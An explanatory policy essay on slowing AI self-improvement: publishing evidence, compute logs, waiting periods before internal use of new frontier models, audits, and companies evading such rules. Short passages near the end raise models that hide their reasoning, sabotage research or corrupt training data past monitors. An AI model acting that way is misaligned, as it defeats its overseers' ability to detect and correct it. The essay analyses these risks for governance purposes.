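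The case for publishing evidence is strongest where experts disagree about how to interpret it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to rely on auditors to verify companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. The same problems apply to claims about what is speeding up AI research. An auditor can easily confirm that staff got a model on 24 February, but deciding whether AI caused 40% or 80% of a speed-up requires an argument that many critics could help test. However, the evidence needed for that argument is also what competitors would most like to see.

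One possible compromise is for companies to give some information only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, which METR has proposed, according to a summary by PulseAugur. METR also warns that disclosure duties could discourage companies from looking for risks, since a company doesn't have to report a problem it hasn't found. Requiring every developer to make the same few measurements would make it harder for companies to avoid looking.

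Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a single reporting standard for California, New York and the EU. Whenever a developer deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would write a risk report arguing that the model was safe to use. The report could generally cover only the developer's most capable or most dangerous internal model. The developer would give information about threats from its own staff mainly to regulators and include less of it in the public summary.

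Tying the report to internal deployment would fix the main timing problem with quarterly summaries. Regulators would learn of an important model at about the time staff got it, even if the company never released it. The company would still decide what counts as "substantially more capable", so a series of small improvements could go unreported. A fixed trigger, such as a gain of 3 points on an agreed index since the last report, would be harder to avoid. However, the uncertainty in a single model's score is more than 3 points.

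*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring computing power instead. Each company would log all its work in chip-hours, including which model was involved and whether the work was research, internal use or service to customers. It would then publish the totals. In the paper's example, research on capabilities normally takes 66% of a company's computing power, but 20% if the company has agreed to slow down. If the entries were dated, an auditor could see when internal use of a model began and how quickly it grew.

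Companies would have strong reasons to misclassify their work if a slowdown depended on these logs. Dean and Larsen think the basic version isn't robust enough for that, but extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. The basic version might be good enough for tracking internal use, where companies would have no limit to evade.

Governments could also obtain the redacted evidence without making it public. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's assessment at all, but thinks Congress should see the full version and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A second group of experts could then read the evidence confidentially and test METR's judgement about what is causing the acceleration, without giving competitors the details. This would cover only Anthropic, however, because no other company is known to have commissioned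 or allowed a study that Congress could request.

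## Would a waiting period before internal use slow the cycle?

A waiting period would slow AI self-improvement, but probably not by much. Forecasters who simulated a ban on using each new model for AI research during the model's first 60 days found that it would delay superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would meanwhile keep using models that were only slightly worse.

### The three proposals

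*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for AI legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors, and those build theirs, without any human intervention or understanding. AI can't do this yet, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon and that no company should let it. He therefore proposes a waiting period before a company may use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially.

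Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable.

Patel likes the idea of a waiting period but wants the public to have the model during it. Under Patel's proposal, no model could help build its successor until it had been publicly deployed for at least 90 days. Companies wouldn't have to release every model, and they could take as long as they needed to build safeguards. The public version might refuse to do advanced machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for that research while its American developer waited.

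Under Brinton's proposal, companies could use only publicly released models in their internal research, starting on the day of release. Brinton doesn't think this would slow progress enough by itself, but expects it to make progress more visible without costing the companies much revenue.

The table applies each rule to Claude Mythos Preview. The assumptions are that the wait would have started on 24 February 2026, when staff got the model, and that the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June would have counted as Mythos Preview's public release.

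| Rule | First day of use in capabilities research | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 February | 0 days |
| Anthropic's experiment | 10 March | 14 days |
| Amodei | 25 April to 25 May | 60 to 90 days |
| Brinton | 9 June | 105 days |
| Patel | 7 September | 195 days |

In practice, Brinton's and Patel's rules would have given Anthropic a strong reason to release the model sooner. Its researchers also wouldn't have had to keep using Claude Opus 4.6. Under Brinton's rule, they could have switched in mid-April to Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about 5 AECI points lower than Mythos Preview.

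The rules would have different effects on Anthropic now. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Under the 14-day rule, researchers can still use each new model two weeks after training, and the capability gap will grow if Anthropic develops better models during the pause. Under Patel's or Brinton's rule, the pause would also keep new models out of capabilities research.

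### What the delay model predicts

In the simple model of delay, capability grows at a rate λ = b · e^(−λτ), where b is the strength of the feedback and τ is the time before an improvement helps with further research. A waiting period increases τ. If b is 1 per year, raising the delay from three months to six cuts the growth rate from 0.82 to 0.70 per year, or about 14%. Capability then doubles every 11.8 months instead of every 10.2.

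Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a much longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Under their proposal, companies would use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The next table starts from a three-month delay and shows how much different waits would reduce the growth rate.

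| Added delay | Corresponding proposal | Reduction, b = 1 per year | Reduction, b = 4 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's experiment | 2.5% | 5% |
| 60 days | Amodei's minimum, or Brinton's rule with a two-month release lag | 10% | 18% |
| 3 months | Amodei's 90 days | 14% | 25% |
| 5 months | Patel's rule with a two-month release lag | 20% | 35% |
| 9 months | Lifland and colleagues | 30% | 47% |

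The earlier rough estimate was that early access made Anthropic's progress about 15% faster. Its staff were about two months ahead of the public, so a 60-day wait would roughly cancel that lead and slow progress by about 13%. This is between the two figures in the table's 60-day row, although the estimate is weak evidence.

The total delay can be longer than the wait itself, because the wait applies to every new improvement. If capability has to grow by a factor of K, a short wait w delays that point by about

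ln K × w / (1 + λτ)

The denominator accounts for a partial offset. Once progress slows, an older model is not as far behind the newest one, so researchers lose less by having to use it. A 60-day wait delays a tenfold increase in capability by about 110 days if b is 1, and 83 days if b is 4. With stronger feedback, the wait slows progress by a larger percentage but delays the increase by fewer days, because the whole increase takes about one year instead of nearly three.

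### What the simulations predict

More detailed simulations give delays of a similar size. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the same period, it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

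Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, look further ahead, to superintelligence (ASI), and find that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Both they and Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement between their results isn't independent confirmation.

Adding up the waits gives a larger figure. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude will lead to an AI that Anthropic can't control. If nothing improved during each 14-day wait, the company would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, and Häggström considers even this far too little. The simulated delay is less than half as long, mainly because research continues during the wait.

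Amodei argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals wouldn't gain that much time. Limiting computing power might gain more. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would gain a year.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think a limit on computing power is about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The limit slows research immediately. A waiting period takes nothing away on the day it starts, because researchers keep the models they already have, and its effect grows only as newer models appear.

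### Why the effect could be smaller or larger

Companies can move much of the affected work to other models. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, other models used most of the computing power this freed. The wait would also overlap with tests companies already run. If a company normally tests a model for 30 days before using it in research, a 60-day rule adds only 30 days. And if the main limit on research is a shortage of chips, waiting two months for a slightly better assistant may barely slow it.

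Companies could also keep improving their methods during the wait. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that delaying training runs without slowing research creates a "software overhang", a stock of improvements that companies haven't yet used. Capability could then jump when training resumes, and a rival could steal the improvements in the meantime. Lifland's simulations suggest that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

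A waiting period would slow the cycle more if the agency extended it, or if AI did so much of the research that the delay became the main limit on the research's speed, as in Burtsev's extreme case. A wait might also give testers time to find a serious fault, and the company might then decide not to use the model. The estimates above exclude this possibility, which could be the most valuable effect of a waiting period.

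### Which models would have to wait?

A rule for "new models" is hard to apply when a company saves checkpoints every few days and keeps improving them. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes applying the wait to each checkpoint instead. A company would send an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90.

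If a company filed a checkpoint every week under a 60-day rule, its staff would still get a new version every week, but each would be 60 days old.

annawang's rule would cover a whole model family once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. This comparison prevents a company from avoiding the rule through small steps. Suppose "substantially" meant 3 AECI points and a model improved by 1 point a month. No version would be 3 points better than the one before it, but the third would be 3 points better than the last model to complete its wait. Because AECI scores are so uncertain, companies and auditors would often disagree about whether a model had crossed the line. annawang would penalise a company that wrongly said its model wasn't covered.

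The start of the wait matters as much as its length. If it starts at the first checkpoint, most of it may pass during training, and staff can use the final model almost immediately. If every change to the weights restarts it, a company that finds a fault during testing has a reason not to fix it. annawang would let the auditor approve a particular checkpoint early in an emergency, such as when a company needs a corrected model to counter one already causing harm, but ordinary fixes would still have to wait.

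The rule would let a company keep training a checkpoint during the waiting period. annawang thinks blocking training would encourage companies to submit fewer checkpoints for testing and would create the same kind of overhang that Lifland describes.

### What counts as helping to build a successor?

Anthropic's promise covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so it depends on what the researchers intend. Dean and Larsen instead classify work by its effects, so they count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. This category includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training better models, and using AI assistants for any of these. They admit that there is no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline, but they think this is acceptable if work outside the category can't improve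 capabilities much.

Even safety testing can help developers build the next model, because the only way to learn how well a model does AI research is to let it do some. For example, OpenAI's test on the NanoGPT speedrun produced a training idea that later speedrun entries cited. A rule could forbid a company to use such a result during the waiting period, but its researchers would already know the idea.

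annawang's rule avoids most of these arguments because it bans every internal use except safety testing. An auditor wouldn't have to decide whether a particular piece of code would help the next model. The disadvantage is that a new model couldn't fix the billing software either.

### Who could verify compliance?

Besides the dates, an auditor would need a full account of the company's computing power and a way to tell internal work from external work. Lifland's essay on verified disclosures points out that a company could run a restricted model on chips the auditor doesn't know about, or disguise internal work as customer use. It could also give the research to a model it had already deployed to customers and bring the results back inside, or use a competitor's new model.

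The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would provide some of this information, including any research jobs that a model started. Companies might publish a summary every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects they had classified as non-capabilities work. An independent auditor would check the summary. Amodei also wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees have, as Anthropic has begun to do with METR. These evaluators could ask researchers which models they use, but might not notice a hidden data centre.

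Patel's and Brinton's rules are easier to check in one respect, because everyone can see when a company releases a model. An auditor would still have to confirm that the internal model was the same one the company had released. Patel would accept the release of Fable as permission to use Mythos, another configuration of the same model. But if any weaker configuration counted, a company could release an expensive, tightly restricted version that hardly anyone used, and the 90 days would pass without much public testing.

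### Companies and countries outside the rule

A company that waits alone falls behind, and how far depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose two equally capable companies start from a three-month delay, and one adds a 60-day wait. In the delay model, the company that didn't add the wait is 17% more capable after two years if b is 1, and more than twice as capable if b is 4. Häggström criticises Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should slow down regardless of what its competitors do.

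If a rule covered only internal use, a company might release a model on the day it finished training, and its rivals could use that model for their own research while its developer waited. elifland and romeo therefore distinguish internal-only rules from "uniform" ones, which also cover models available outside the company. Letting the public version refuse advanced machine-learning research, as Patel suggests, would have a similar effect to a uniform rule if the refusals were reliable.

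American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so a delay of about four months could use up much of the American lead if that lead is only a few months. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important advantage is computing power, of which the US has about nine times as much as China. As AI does more of the research, more chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments, so the US could slow down somewhat and still stay ahead. Parrack adds that this argument could fail, for example if export controls stopped working or if China pooled its chips and American companies couldn't.

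Lifland and colleagues add that slower progress in the US would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and weaker methods to steal. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the US has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. These arguments make a wait of two or three months seem acceptable, but they are less convincing for the many years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary, which would probably require an international agreement.

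### Is a model that is unsafe for the public also unsafe for research?

Patel argues that if a company doesn't trust a model enough to release it, it shouldn't let that model train the next one. He considers building a successor the most dangerous use of a model.

One objection is that public release and internal use pose different threats. A public model has to withstand users who try one prompt after another until it helps them build a weapon, whereas a company knows who its employees are and can record what they do. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the risk of cyberattacks, for example, but that risk is little evidence of whether the model would sabotage the company's research. A model could be unsafe to release because it does whatever its users ask, and still be fairly safe with a small group of vetted researchers.

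Patel replies that a company has to solve all the problems of public release anyway before it can trust a model to build its successor. If its monitors can't detect when a model is helping someone make a bioweapon, he says, the company can't rely on them to detect a group of agents corrupting the training data for future models.

This reply is strongest when the company doubts the model itself, because a model that hides its reasoning, as Mills's sources say some internal models do, is hard to monitor whoever is using it. The reply is weaker when the company worries only about malicious users, because the failure of a filter for dangerous biology questions doesn't show that a monitor for sabotage will fail too. A model with excellent filters may also be safe enough to sell but not trustworthy enough to design its successor, so 90 days of public use wouldn't prove that it was ready for that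 work.

Limiting use to vetted staff doesn't remove the danger either. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that internal use can involve serious misuse as well as misaligned models, and that thieves may steal a powerful model's weights even if the company only stores them. The AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say in Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) that companies have often not deployed safeguards on their internal models. Where that is true, staff are using a less protected version than customers would get.

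In AdamYedidia's version of Patel's argument, a company should take the smaller risk before the larger one. This version can work even if public release and research use pose different safety problems. But it depends on public release being the smaller risk and revealing enough about the model to justify the harm users might do with it. That is doubtful for a model whose main danger is hacking, at least until its safeguards work.

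*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, supports linking the two decisions for a different reason. It opposes delaying public releases unless companies also delay development and internal use. Patel's and Brinton's rules create that link, but Amodei's waiting period alone doesn't. A government could instead require a model to pass tests for sabotage and deception before it does any capabilities research, whether or not the company releases it. That would address much of Patel's concern about safety without giving the public a dangerous hacking tool, but outsiders still wouldn't see what the model could do.
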